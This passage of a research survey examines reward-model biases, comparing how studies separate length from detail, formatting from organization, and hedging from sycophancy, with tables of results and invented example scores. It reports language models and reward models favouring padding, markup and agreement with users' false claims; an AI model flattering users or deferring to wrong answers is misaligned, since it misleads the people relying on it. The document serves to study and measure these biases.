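One way to split length statistically is to predict it from true quality and treat the unexplained remainder as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this split may not match the causal one. If good writers also happen to repeat themselves, quality will predict repetition, and the method will classify that repetition as legitimate. Separating the mechanisms requires interventions, trusted quality labels or stronger assumptions about what causes what.

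The relationship between length and score can also change with length. One study that Lamparth and colleagues cite found that it flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. A regression on short answers could therefore give a substantial direct reliance on length, while one on long answers gives almost none. This is one reason measurements on an audit distribution may not carry over to the responses a language model produces after training. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that audit scores alone can't distinguish a bias that a correction removed from one that it moved elsewhere.

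### When hidden factors can be recovered

Some theoretical results are more encouraging. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden factors generate each text, some spurious and some relevant to quality. They prove that a developer can recover the relevant factors under either of two sets of conditions.

The simpler result requires a surrogate, a measured variable such as response length that stands for the unwanted feature. Hidden factors that are statistically independent of the surrogate count as free of bias, and the rest count as spurious. The hidden factors must determine the text reversibly, so that the text contains enough information to recover them. The distribution of anything involving the spurious factors must also differ between at least two values of the surrogate. Under these conditions, a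 model that perfectly matches the data recovers the bias-free factors as a group, though not necessarily individually.

If the surrogate is length and detailed answers tend to be longer, detail isn't independent of the surrogate, so the definition classes it as spurious. A reward model built on the remaining factors then couldn't use detail. A developer could avoid this by varying length at random while keeping detail fixed, but that requires editing responses, not just collecting more of them.

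Instead of a surrogate, the other result requires several annotators with different habits. Each annotator's reward must be a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and the possible weightings must vary in as many independent directions as there are factors. Every annotator must use all the factors relevant to quality, and no spurious factor may influence every annotator. The relevant factors are then the ones that all annotators use. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that if a spurious factor influenced every annotator, nobody could distinguish it from a relevant one.

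Ordinary preference data probably don't meet these conditions. A developer would need to know which annotator made each choice. The theorem also concerns numerical rewards, whereas most datasets record only the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that often at most one annotator scores each pair, which makes it hard to compare annotators' habits directly. Adding annotators can help meet one condition on shared factors while breaking the other. It becomes more likely that someone is indifferent to length, as the theorem requires, but also that someone never checks facts, which would remove accuracy from the shared set.

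Ng and colleagues' experiments cover only the case where the surrogate is known. On artificial data, the recovered factors matched the true ones well, with an average R² of 0.83 (1 is perfect). In a test with the inserted phrase "Yes, you are right.", the method's lowest accuracy across several test mixtures was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. This is a real improvement, but the researchers could label the phrase exactly because they had inserted it themselves, and ordinary answers come with no such label for length or detail.

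Even if all the conditions held, the guarantee would cover only the separation of relevant factors from spurious ones, whereas a held-out test requires distinguishing biases from one another. Ng and colleagues explicitly don't try to recover the spurious factors, so two biases could both end up in the discarded group without any indication of whether they belong to one family or two.

### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

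Joshi and colleagues divide features in a more practical way, using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing a feature would change the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. An irrelevant feature, such as a director's name, scores low on both. A necessary but insufficient feature, such as the word "not", has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency.

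Their labels come from classification tasks, but the idea extends to labels for whether a response is good. The table applies the idea to these features, based on judgment rather than measurement.

| Feature | Removing it from a good answer | Adding it to a poor answer | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Leaves it as good, or improves it | Leaves it poor | Irrelevant |
| Relevant detail | Often makes it worse | Doesn't rescue a wrong conclusion | Necessary, not sufficient |
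| List markers | Usually changes little | Leaves it poor | Mostly irrelevant |
| Good organization | Can make instructions impossible to follow | Doesn't correct false steps | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Warranted confidence | Leaves the user needlessly unsure | Doesn't make a true but off-topic answer useful | Necessary, not sufficient |

Warranted confidence differs from a confident tone because it also depends on whether the evidence supports the answer, which makes it what Joshi and colleagues call a composite feature. The types also depend on the prompt. Detail is a fault when the user asks for one word, and list markers matter when the user asks for a list. Similarly, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best degree of conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing.

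A reward model should respond to relevant detail and ignore padding, so length and detail call for different behavior however strongly they correlate. The same is true of formatting and organization. This is a reason to put the two members of each pair in separate families, but it concerns how a reward model should behave. A particular reward model may still respond to both members of a pair through the same internal features.

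Two common definitions of a spurious correlation do not capture this distinction. As *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) explains, one definition counts any correlation between a single feature and the label as spurious, while the other counts only correlations without a direct causal explanation. Under the broader definition, a dataset would be flawed if its annotators preferred answers with relevant facts.

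The distinction also changes how an evaluator should test for a bias. An evaluator can fairly add padding to an answer and check that the score stays the same, but shouldn't expect the same score after removing relevant facts, because that makes the answer worse. The evaluator could instead compare correct and incorrect answers with equal detail, but then other differences between the answers affect the result. Joshi and colleagues found this problem when they tested whether models wrongly conclude that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. The language model RoBERTa-large correctly rejected the conclusion 56.2% of the time on one set of such pairs and 93.6% of the time on another with similarly high overlap. The harder set used grammatical constructions that were rare in training, so the lower score didn't reflect only a reliance on shared words.

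Removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation can do more damage than the bias itself. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap, accuracy on the affected examples dropped sharply, whereas removing information about an irrelevant "!!" at the end of a sentence had little effect. A developer who suppressed a reward model's response to detail along with its response to length would risk the same kind of loss.

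## Experiments that separate length from detail and formatting from organization

Long answers with no added detail and well-organized answers without formatting are rare among ordinary responses, so researchers usually create edited pairs by having a language model rewrite existing answers. The value of these experiments depends on what else the rewrite changes.

### What a second rewrite corrects

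*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem using film reviews. The researchers took reviews that start with a vowel, misspelled 30% of the words, and told GPT-4o to make the reviews start with a consonant. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, which suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, as it nearly always does whatever the instruction. When the researchers had it rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the right result, that the first letter makes no difference.

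RATE is the name of this procedure. Let y be a response that has the feature, y₀ a rewrite without it, and y₁ a rewrite of y₀ that puts the feature back. A single-rewrite comparison uses r(x, y) − r(x, y₀). RATE uses

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

and averages it over many responses. If a response starts without the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The researchers also average the two groups separately, since lengthening a short answer and trimming a long one may change the score by different amounts. In the spelling experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the share of misspelled words rose. The single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of unedited reviews both moved further from zero.

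The second rewrite can also change conclusions about length. Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight randomly chosen forum answers and their rewrites. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by 0.019 points on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher five times, by an average of 0.002. One reason is that rewriting can also fix errors, as when a longer rewrite corrects an original's "form" to "from". Eight answers are far too few to settle anything, but in the full experiments, plain comparisons also gave much larger length effects than RATE did across the reward models tested. The researchers suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

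RATE gives correct averages under two assumptions. The unintended changes must be equally likely in both directions of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on the feature under study. Spelling meets the first assumption because GPT-4o corrects it in both directions. Added facts probably don't meet it, because a language model may add facts to lengthen an answer and cut them when it shortens the answer again. The longer version then has more facts in every pair, and the second rewrite can't cancel the difference.

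This makes a small length effect hard to interpret. The reward model's score may not depend on length, or it may rise for the added facts and fall about as much for the padding. Reber and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the wording of the instruction determines which feature the rewrite changes. An instruction to make a response longer doesn't specify what the extra words should contain.

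### Five features and three judges per pair

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied RATE to the five biases on their list, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to strengthen the feature, then rewrote that version to weaken it. The two rewrites form the pair. Four open reward models scored every pair, and three people said which version they preferred. Paid participants judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves, because many of those questions required expertise in language processing.

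The experiments use two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model's choice differs from the judges' majority choice. If people prefer the more structured version in 80% of pairs, a good reward model should prefer it about as often, so the ideal skew isn't necessarily 50%.

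| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Miscalibration | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | At least 26% (implied by the two skews) | 71.9% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% | 80.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% | 77.3% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% | 85.7% |
| Sycophancy | Below people's | About 50% | 40.6% | 74.1% |

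The jargon results show why a human comparison is necessary. People chose the jargon-heavy version in only about a fifth of pairs, while the reward models chose it slightly less than half the time, a rate that would look unbiased on its own. Two judges choosing independently at these rates would disagree on 48.5% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people at least that often, so their choices on these pairs were almost useless for predicting which version people preferred.

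The human standard is weakest for length, where agreement was 71.9%. This figure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it can't fall below 66.7% once the researchers have dropped ties and three-way splits. The judges were therefore unanimous on only about 16% of the remaining length pairs, compared with about 57% for vagueness. Some of the reward models' apparent errors on length may be cases where people disagree, perhaps because the longer versions gave some readers information they wanted.

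The sample edit for length supports that possibility. The instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but as the answer grew from 10 words to 41, it gained facts and technical terms. It also became less certain. The short version says exercise "improves" heart health, while the long one says people "may experience" the benefit. If this sample is typical, the length test measures a combined response to length, detail, jargon and hedging. A developer who trained a reward model on such pairs and held out jargon as a new family for testing would already have trained the model against jargon.

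The vagueness test comes closer to testing detail. Its second instruction is to write a more specific answer of roughly the same length as the vague one, so differences in length should explain little of the result. The answers can still differ in formatting. In the example printed in the paper, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one divides its claims among eight labeled topics, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". The reward models scored the vague answer higher, while people preferred the specific one. Either the broad coverage or the labels may have raised the vague answer's score.

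### Length without information

Separating padding from detail requires controlling what the extra words contain. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality of a response into two parts, desirability and information mass, and assumes that quality rises with their sum. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length.

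In their main experiments, GPT-4 compared altered answers with its own ordinary answers to 805 instructions, so a win rate of 50% means the alteration made no difference. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated material also lost to ordinary answers with a similar information mass. Answers written to cover the topic thoroughly won 65.8% of the time, and answers restricted to the most important points won only 16.0%. Human judges gave similar win rates for these last two types, 61.6% and 10.8%.

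GPT-4 therefore preferred longer answers when they contained more information and rejected them when they only repeated the same content. This is good evidence for treating padding and detail as separate features, at least for this judge. It is weaker evidence about ordinary padding, because a reader notices three identical copies immediately. Phrases such as "it is worth saying that" are much less conspicuous, and GPT-4 might tolerate or even reward them.

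The researchers then compared each answer with one of similar length, within a range of 200 words. The win rate of the thorough answers fell from 65.8% to 55.4%. This drop can't all be attributed to length, because the longer comparison answers probably contained more information too. Matching by length therefore removes some of the advantage of detail as well as that of padding.

Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and thorough answers with ten reward models then in common use. All ten scored the thorough answers highest and the concise ones lowest, with averages of 4.09 for thorough, 3.23 for ordinary and 1.16 for concise. The researchers call this length bias, but they had asked for more complete answers, so the reward models may have been rewarding completeness. One of the ten appears to be FsfairX, which Reber and colleagues also tested. Its score rose from −1.40 for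 concise answers to 2.68 for thorough ones, although RATE found that plain comparisons exaggerate its response to length. The two results are compatible if the model mostly rewards information, because Hu and colleagues asked for more coverage, while Reber and colleagues asked only for more words.

### Newer reward models and wordy math

Those scores come from reward models from around 2024. In the math experiment described earlier, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them among the strongest available in 2026. They found that several newer models penalize wordiness, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a wordy correct one. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with both a concise correct answer (about 171 words) and a wordy correct one (about 477). A reward model that scores answers only on correctness should pick the correct answer equally often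 in both comparisons.

The fifth, an older model based on DeBERTa, picked the ordinary correct answers no more often than chance but usually picked the wordy correct ones. Anyone who tested it only on wordy answers would have concluded that it could recognize correct math.

For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, the direction of the length effect depends on how it is measured. The model's scores rise with length across the varied responses in RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.27. But they fall when a response is edited to be wordier, and Fein and colleagues count the model among those that penalize wordiness. Good answers to ordinary questions may tend to be longer, and some of the correlation may come from differences between prompts.

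The math answers separate wordiness from correctness, but they don't separate padding from useful detail. Three hundred extra words might restate the question, or they might explain each step for a reader who needs it. The experiment also lacks a wordy wrong answer. Adding one would show whether a model that rewards wordy correct answers does so because of the length itself or because the extra words make correct reasoning easier to recognize.

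### Edits that isolate padding

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses two kinds of edit to responses. The first changes length while keeping the meaning, by adding or removing filler, redundant sentences and roundabout phrasing. The second changes content while keeping the length roughly constant, by removing details or substituting different information. A classifier checks whether the meaning has stayed the same, and responses count as equally long if they fall in the same one of five length ranges.

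The researchers diagnose length bias by changing an answer's length without changing its meaning. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. The researchers shorten A to the length of B, then score the pair again. If the reward model now prefers B, its original choice depended on the extra words. They make several such edits to the answers in each pair and flag the pair as biased if more than half of the edits reverse the choice.

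The meaning-preserving edits include changes of format, so some pairs test formatting as well as length. An evaluator testing for padding should leave out the format changes. The length-preserving edits can't isolate the loss of detail, whatever instructions are used to produce them. If an answer loses 20 words of fact and stays the same length, 20 other words have to replace them, so the comparison is always between detail and something else, often filler.

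Comparing three versions of an answer, like the plain, padded and detailed answers about exercise, avoids most of this ambiguity. The padded answer's score minus the plain answer's score gives the effect of filler, and the detailed answer's score minus the padded answer's score gives the effect of replacing filler with facts. The example below uses invented scores to show what a two-version test would miss.

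| Reward model | Plain | Padded | Detailed | Effect of filler | Effect of replacing filler with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |

An edit that adds words and facts together raises both reward models' scores from 1.0 to 1.5, even though the first has a length bias and the second penalizes padding and rewards information, as it probably should. Training the second model against length could only do harm.

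The published edits differ in how close they come to this standard.

| Edit | What changes with length | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues: "longer", with a second rewrite | Possibly facts | Length from spelling and similar side effects |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues: "longer", with a second rewrite | In the sample, facts, jargon and hedging | Little beyond length in a broad sense |
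| Hu and colleagues: three copies | Obvious repetition | Blatant padding from information |
| Hu and colleagues: thorough answers | Information | Neither length nor detail alone |
| Fein and colleagues: wordy math | Possibly explanation | Wordiness from correctness |
| Kim and colleagues: filler and redundancy | Little else, without the format changes | Padding from content |

Only the last edit changes ordinary padding while holding content fixed. Its result still depends on a classifier detecting when a supposedly redundant sentence has added content, so a person should read a sample of the pairs, as Reber and colleagues recommend for theirs.

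### When people want the longer answer

How much detail a reward model should reward depends on the question, so even a clean measurement of detail doesn't settle it. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that people usually want a fuller answer when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, and a direct answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy.

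They divided comparisons from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups, then measured how often different reward models disagreed with the annotators. The balanced-data method balances the training data by length, and ODIN learns separate scores for length and quality.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors, length-neutral group | Errors, length-sensitive group |
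|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The two earlier corrections fixed many errors in one group but created so many in the other that overall accuracy fell. Bu and colleagues also learn separate scores for length and quality, but add a component that uses the prompt to set how much length counts. Their method makes more errors than the other corrections in the length-neutral group and far fewer in the length-sensitive one. Its scores have almost no overall correlation with length (−0.02, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary model), even though it still uses length on some prompts.

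The researchers divided the data by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. They didn't ask annotators what length they preferred, though the group names suggest that annotators wanted longer answers to some questions. A reward model that favors long answers will do well wherever annotators chose the longer one, whatever their reason. The results show that a uniform length correction discards something that helps predict people's choices, but they can't show whether people valued the length itself or the information that came with it.

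A reward model should almost never give credit for padding, so an evaluator can test padding with a broad mixture of prompts. Testing detail requires at least two sets of prompts, one in which people want more information and one in which they want a short answer. With only one set, a method that makes a reward model indifferent to detail could look like an improvement while making the model worse on the other kind of prompt.

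### Formatting tests that leave order alone

Researchers have separated formatting from organization less thoroughly than length from detail. In their structure test, Bharadwaj and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to make the answer "more structured" and change nothing else. GPT-4o could do this through formatting, such as adding bullets, or through organization, such as grouping related points or moving the conclusion to the top. The instruction printed for the second rewrite, which should make the answer less structured, duplicates the one for removing agreement with the user. This may be only a printing mistake, but it leaves unclear how the researchers made the less structured versions.

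Reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of these pairs, and people chose it about as often. The preference for lists in the training data was weaker, at 65.5%, probably because ordinary responses also differ in many other ways. Both figures suggest that people like structured answers, but they don't show whether people like the list markers or the clearer arrangement that may come with them. This makes it hard to tell how much of the reward models' preference is a bias.

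Zhang and colleagues, cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, found that preferences for lists, emojis and other stylistic markers are widespread in preference models and that alignment training can easily amplify them. Emojis are a useful comparison for lists because they seldom organize text. A reward model that favors both may be responding to visual decoration in general. A preference for organization is more plausible if the model favors lists but ignores emojis, though it might still be responding to the list markers themselves.

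The 2024 benchmark RM-Bench varies style and correctness independently. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one shows whether an attractive style can make a reward model choose a wrong answer. The comparison between the two detailed styles is the most useful for telling biases apart, because they differ mainly in formatting. The step from concise to detailed changes both length and information, so it can't separate their effects, and the thorough answers in Hu and colleagues' experiment have the same problem.

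SteerRM makes pairs by stripping the markup from Markdown answers. Like the two detailed styles, the versions in each pair differ in markup but keep the points in the same order. None of the experiments described here changes the order or grouping of ideas while keeping the markup fixed, so they can show that a reward model favors markup but not whether it responds to organization at all.

### A four-cell test of markup and order

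An evaluator could fill this gap by writing four versions of each answer, with the points either grouped or shuffled and formatted as either bullets or plain text. Suppose a user asks whether to rent or buy a home, and the answer has three sentences about cost and three about flexibility. The grouped versions keep the sentences on each topic together, and the shuffled versions alternate between the two topics. The bulleted versions put a bullet before each sentence. All four contain the same sentences, so length, facts and tone stay constant.

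Each sentence in an answer must make sense in any position, without words such as "therefore" or "this". The bulleted versions shouldn't have headings, because a heading that fits the grouped points would be wrong for the shuffled ones. Step-by-step instructions are a poor choice because shuffling them can make the answer false or even dangerous, for example by putting "restore the power" before "connect the wires" in instructions for replacing a light switch. A reward model might then give the shuffled version a low score because of the error rather than the poor organization.

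The invented scores below illustrate one possible result.

| | Plain text | Bullets | Gain from bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Shuffled | 1.2 | 2.4 | +1.2 |
| Gain from grouping | +0.8 | +0.2 | |

Grouping raises this reward model's score by 0.8 points in plain text but only 0.2 with bullets, so bullets remove most of the penalty for poor organization. Comparing only the plain and bulleted versions of the grouped answer would show a moderate preference for bullets, but not that bullets help a badly organized answer twice as much.

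Other patterns would have different implications for the two families.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Consequence for bias families |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets raise the score and grouping doesn't | The reward model responds to markup and overlooks organization | The formatting bias is real, and organization isn't a bias this model has |
| Grouping raises the score and bullets don't | The reward model responds to organization | A preference for lists in ordinary data may come from their better order |
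| Both raise it, by the same amount in every row and column | The two effects add together | Separate families are plausible |
| Bullets help more when the points are shuffled | Bullets partly take the place of organization | The families overlap, and training against one may change the other |
| Bullets help only when the points are grouped | Bullets may make good organization easier to detect | Penalizing bullets may also remove credit for organization |
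| Neither changes the score | The reward model ignores both on these prompts | The test can't separate the families for this model |

People should judge the same four versions. If they find the bulleted shuffled answer acceptable, a reward model that scores it highly isn't making a mistake. The evaluator should also include questions for which order doesn't matter, such as a request for five films set in Paris. If shuffling those answers changes the score, the reward model would be sensitive to position or wording, and the evaluator could subtract that change from the change on other questions before attributing the rest to organization. Shuffling each answer several ways would also help, because a single shuffle may happen to read well.

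## Experiments and observations on confidence and sycophancy

An answer that agrees with a user often states the user's view as plain fact, while a correction often starts with a hedge such as "I could be wrong, but". Where responses follow this pattern, a reward model that penalizes hedging will tend to favor agreement, even if the user's opinion has no effect on its scores. A reward model that favors agreement will likewise seem to favor confidence. Part of each feature's total association with the score then comes from the model's direct reliance on the other feature, as with length and detail.

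The strength of the pattern depends on the responses. Disagreement about a personal matter probably comes with more hedging than a correction in arithmetic, so an evaluator should measure the correlation on the audit distribution instead of assuming it. Edited pairs can create the same problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues' flattering edit was also more emphatic, so a reward model trained against edits like it might learn to discount emphasis as well as flattery.

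### The cost of a hedge

Fein and colleagues tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of short answers to questions from four datasets. They measured accuracy as how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an unhedged wrong one, with and without the hedge on the correct answer. The hedge reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest, scored the hedged correct answer higher in only 26.5% of pairs on grade-school math.

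A reward model should also prefer a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one, but on the same math questions Skywork-Llama-8B did so only 0.7% of the time. The strength of the bias varies by dataset. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer in 5.6% of pairs on math, but in 62.6% on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options.

Penalizing hedges might be reasonable if the reward models treated a hedge as a warning that an answer was wrong. A model that wrongly ranked the correct answer below another should then prefer the hedged version of the correct answer. But the four newer models' preference for directness depended very little on which answer they ranked first. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, they preferred the direct version of the correct answer 96% to 100% of the time when they had ranked that answer first, and 82% to 99%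 of the time when they hadn't.

Some of the penalty may come from length. The hedge expands "The answer is Paris" from four words to eleven, and several of these reward models penalized wordiness in the math experiment. DeBERTa, which favored wordy answers there, had the smallest hedging penalty, at 9.4 points. That fits the length explanation, but DeBERTa was close to chance before the hedge, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Testing an equally long opening that expresses no doubt would help separate the effect of length from the effect of expressing doubt.

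### Stated confidence ratings

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided most of the length problem by adding a numerical confidence rating instead of a phrase. They appended either a high rating (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to responses from a standard test of reward models. The prompt asked for the rating and explained the scale. They then compared two copies of the same response that differed only in the rating.

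The experiment tested ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained directly on preferences that can also score responses. Both consistently favored the copy of a response with the higher confidence rating, whether annotators had originally chosen or rejected that response. When the rejected response had a high rating and the chosen one had a low rating, the models picked the rejected response much more often than they had without ratings.

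This preference could come from a bias toward larger numbers, but not from facts, tone or agreement with the user, because the text is identical. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favored particular numbers on such scales, so their version used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead. They recorded which word each reward model scored highest after an answer, then measured how well this choice correlated with the model's accuracy on the question. The correlation ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

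Skywork-Llama-8B did best on ratings, even though hedging reduced its accuracy by 27.1 points, more than the average. These results are compatible because one measures how much hedging reduces accuracy and the other measures whether preferred ratings vary with accuracy. But they are a reason to check that hedging phrases and ratings draw on the same learned response before putting both in a "confidence" family.

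Assertive tone may also be distinct from stated numerical confidence. Lamparth and colleagues make this distinction when discussing a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, which reported preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's writing more assertive. The study compared models with different starting points and training data, so differences other than this training might explain the result.

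The right correction also depends on the answer's quality. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned reward models to prefer high ratings on chosen responses and low ratings on rejected ones. The fine-tuned model favored the low rating on rejected responses, and its ability to tell chosen from rejected responses changed very little when the responses had no ratings.

### When the user suggests an answer

In the user-agreement test described earlier, a user suggests an answer to a question that the reward model already gets right. Fein and colleagues report how often the model agrees with a wrong suggestion (regressive agreement, which should be 0%) and how often it agrees with a correct one (progressive agreement, which should be 100%). The table lists both rates alongside the hedging penalty.

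| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Follows a wrong guess | Agrees with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 84.0% |

DeBERTa had chosen the correct answer to all of these questions, yet the last column shows that it switched away from that answer about 40% of the time when the user suggested it. Sycophancy can't explain this, so adding a guess to the prompt must itself disturb its scores. Some of DeBERTa's 63.3% rate for wrong guesses probably has the same cause. AllenAI-Llama-8B kept the correct answer almost every time the user suggested it, so its 58.3% rate for wrong guesses is much stronger evidence of sycophancy.

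Results also vary by subject. AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong guesses on 75.6% of math questions but only 26.5% of PlausibleQA questions. An evaluator who trained on one dataset and tested on the other could mistake this difference for an effect of training.

In a breakdown by dataset, the researchers use "progressive" in a different sense, to mean how often a correct guess from the user leads the reward model to the right answer on a question it had previously got wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B switched to the right answer on 70% to 96% of such questions, depending on the dataset. Its deference can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the user is right. A method that made it ignore the user's guess would remove both effects, so an evaluator who reported only regressive agreement would overstate the improvement.

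In the table, the two reward models that most often followed wrong guesses had the smallest hedging penalties, and the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.6 across all five models. If hedging bias and sycophancy came from a single learned response, the correlation should be positive. Five models are too few to establish a relationship, especially since three share a training pipeline and DeBERTa performs poorly throughout. The comparison doesn't support treating the biases as one, but it can't rule out a shared cause within a particular model.

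Reward models penalize hedging even in test pairs that contain no user opinion to agree with. Many also favor agreement in a test where neither answer is hedged; its sample answers are all equally direct ("The answer is" followed by an option). Both biases therefore exist independently of the correlation between confidence and agreement in ordinary responses. But neither test varies both features, so the results don't show whether a confident tone increases a reward model's preference for agreement.

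### Agreement, praise and false premises

Sycophancy may contain several biases. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied language models rather than reward models and distinguished sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Repeating a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic agreement, while repeating the correct answer, 6, after the user gives it is genuine agreement. "You are brilliant" counts as praise whether or not the user's claim is correct. They varied the correctness of the claim and the presence of praise independently, and used only questions that the model could answer without the user's claim.

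For each behavior, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over responses that showed it and over responses that didn't. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's activation space. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes, called steering, can make the behavior more or less common. If two behaviors depend on the same mechanism, steering one should also change the other.

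Steering one behavior mostly did not affect the others. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the effects on genuine agreement and praise averaged 1.0 point. The effects were less separate in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points, still about five times the 7.9-point change in another behavior.

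In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreement with a true claim and agreement with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The model apparently represents agreement in general first, then distinguishes the two kinds. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout.

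These results support treating praise and agreement as different kinds of sycophancy in a held-out test. A developer could train a reward model against praise, then test it on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The evidence is indirect because training a language model to score responses may change how it represents them. Vennemeyer and colleagues also note that their strongest tests on realistic conversations concern agreement, since the benchmarks they used don't directly measure praise.

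It is harder to tell which bias family accepting a false premise belongs to. The researchers tested it on SYCON-Bench, a set of conversations in which users assume something false or keep pressing a mistaken belief. Steering the model toward sycophantic agreement made it stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward genuine agreement. Neither changed the rate of praise, so the result separates accepting a false premise from praise. It doesn't show whether accepting a false premise shares a mechanism with agreeing to an explicit false claim, because the researchers calculated new steering directions from SYCON-Bench responses. Applying the direction from the arithmetic questions to these conversations would be a better test of that.

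Sycophancy about facts may also be distinct from sycophancy about opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared factual sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer after a user objects, with opinion sycophancy, in which it abandons a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They trained a simple classifier to detect one kind from a model's activations and tested it on the other. The table gives the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

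| Language model | Trained and tested on factual | Trained on factual, tested on opinion | Trained and tested on opinion | Trained on opinion, tested on factual | Cosine similarity of steering directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 | −0.11 |

Factual and opinion sycophancy look like one bias in Gemma and two in Llama. Steering also separated them in Llama, where the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points and the factual direction changed it by only 19. With the share of responses that fitted neither category kept below the same limit, separate directions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. Two of the reward models in the agreement test are based on Llama 3.1 8B, so the two kinds of sycophancy may be separate in them too,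 but an evaluator would need to check.

Confidence could account for part of this difference between opinion and factual sycophancy. In the opinion examples, the sycophantic response takes a side and the other stays neutral, so the sycophantic one probably sounds more committed. In the factual examples, both responses can be equally definite. Baez and colleagues list topic, length and the wording of the user's objection among their controls, but not how confident the response sounds. They acknowledge that subtle differences between the datasets probably remain. Matching the responses on confidence would show whether opinion sycophancy still looks distinct in Llama.

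### Endorsement in personal advice

The association between sycophancy and other features also depends on how researchers measure sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged each poster to be at fault, so a response that sided with the poster was probably sycophantic.

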